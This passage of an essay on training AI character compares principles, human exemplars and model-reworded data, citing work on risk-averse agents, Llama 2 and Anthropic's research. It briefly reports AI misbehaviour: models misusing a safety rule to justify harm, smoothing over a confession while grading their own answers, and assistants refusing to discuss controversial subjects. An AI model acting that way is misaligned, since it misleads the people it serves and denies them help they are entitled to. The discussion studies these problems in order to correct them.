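They then compared a plain list of five rules with two longer versions, equal in length to each other. One explained the values behind the rules, and the other added many subrules. Both improved behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

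Risk aversion is a useful test because, unlike with most dispositions, the correct choices can be calculated. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models to value a sum of x dollars at −e^(−0.01x). For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.684, so the gamble is worth the same as a sure −100 ln 0.684, or about $38. A model with these values should prefer a sure $39 to the gamble, but the gamble to a sure $37.

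The researchers trained students by on-policy self-distillation, with a description of a risk-averse character in the teacher's prompt. They trained other copies directly on examples of the test's multiple-choice gambles, including one that imitated 1,000 worked answers. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best students based on two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the copies trained on examples. The comparison favours the students somewhat, since each was the best of twelve. On two Gemma models, the copies trained on examples did as well or better. In the character description, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures, and adding worked gambles usually didn't help.

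Dhoot and colleagues included the formula in every description because "risk-averse" alone was too vague, and it also let them detect that one student had become too cautious. But there is no formula for how frankly a consultant should confess. "Be honest with clients" is a good principle, but a model that tends to smooth things over could treat the note about "updated" figures as satisfying it. If the same model also grades the answers, nothing outside it corrects that interpretation, and repeated training could entrench it.

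### Human exemplars in the model's words

A human-written example settles cases that a principle leaves open. The person who wrote the reply to the consultant decided that an email was not enough, that the consultant should take the blame, and that Thursday was too late. If a developer keeps those decisions but lets the model reword the reply, the training data still contains human judgement on a hard case, and training on it causes less of the forgetting that unfamiliar text can cause.

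A developer can partly check a rewritten exemplar by whether it makes the same points as the original, much as a rewritten math solution can be checked by whether it reaches the same number. The developer could turn the exemplar into a short rubric: the answer declines to write the cover note, tells the consultant to say before the board meets that the figure was wrong, names whose mistake it was, and gives the client's position as a reason. The cover note in disguise would fail most of these criteria. However, the rubric tests only whether an answer makes the exemplar's points, not whether the exemplar was right.

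Someone still has to apply the rubric, and a model may do so unreliably. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with one trained on 1,000 school maths problems. GPT-4o preferred the first model's maths answers, even though many were wrong. If good style can outweigh a wrong number in a model's judgement, it can surely outweigh a softened admission, which is harder to spot.

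Rewording can also erase moral and cultural differences. Suppose 14 of 20 writers tell the consultant to call the client at once, while six say to tell a manager first, because where they work apologies come from the firm. Both replies are honest. A model that rewords all 20 as "inform the relevant stakeholders promptly" removes the disagreement, though each rewrite might look acceptable by itself.

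The evidence that models do this is indirect. Llama 2's team found that adding a safety instruction to prompts the model already answered well often made its answers vague and generic. They kept the new answers only where a safety reward model scored them higher than the originals. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to all sorts of harmful prompts. Maiya and colleagues' three models became much more alike after training on one loving character, though that was partly the aim. None of these tests measured what happens to a minority moral view when a model rewords it. A direct test would have a model reword examples from writers with known disagreements, then ask people from the same communities whether they could still recognise each position.

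Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Something similar may be true of demonstrations. Different writers make different mistakes, so a larger sample dilutes them. But if one model rewords every example and tends to favour tact over candour, that bias runs through the whole dataset, and adding more examples reworded by the same model doesn't remove it.

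### Human text left alone

Human-written text is improbable to a model partly because it contains what the model needs to learn. If a model almost never writes "it was your mistake", rewriting an example to make it more familiar may remove that statement. On this view, fluent self-written text is most useful where the model's values are already good, and a developer should accept some forgetting in order to change a bad habit. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, which suggests that earlier habits can be persistent.

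Training on verbatim text also preserves disagreement better, at least in theory. SFT on the 20 replies pushes the model toward the writers' own 14-to-6 split, while training on comparisons can reduce that disagreement. Llama 2's team welcomed the way reinforcement learning removed the worst of the human range, but if most annotators dislike an unfamiliar moral view, the same process will remove that too. Still, it is not clear that a model should reproduce the split, because a consultant who asks twice and gets different advice may conclude that the model is inconsistent.

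The PALMS control experiment weakens the idea that training a model on text unlike its own is enough to correct its behaviour. The extracts from books and Wikipedia were not the model's own text either, but they improved its behaviour less than the 80 answers did. The benefit came mostly from the positions the answers expressed.

Human-written text can also lack moral variety before a model rewrites it. Zhou and colleagues removed forum answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person, and gave their own answers a uniform tone. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect one cultural perspective, formed in the United States. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on value conflict in GPT-3, stresses that anyone using their approach should consider the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

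People can also be wrong about what they want a model to learn. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowd workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Bai and colleagues had to tell workers to prefer answers that explained why the assistant objected. Human text therefore needs checking too, and for most values the only check is another person's judgement.

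A developer may be able to combine the person's text with the model's. Ren and colleagues got good results in mathematics when GPT-4 made minimal corrections to a model's own attempts. A person could edit a model's reply to the consultant in the same way, keeping the greeting and sentence structure but changing "has been updated" to "was wrong, and the mistake was mine". Most of the text would stay familiar to the model, and the improbable words would be the ones the editor had chosen for a moral reason. Editing would also be quicker than writing from scratch. It would work less well when the model's whole approach is mistaken, because the editor would have to replace nearly everything.
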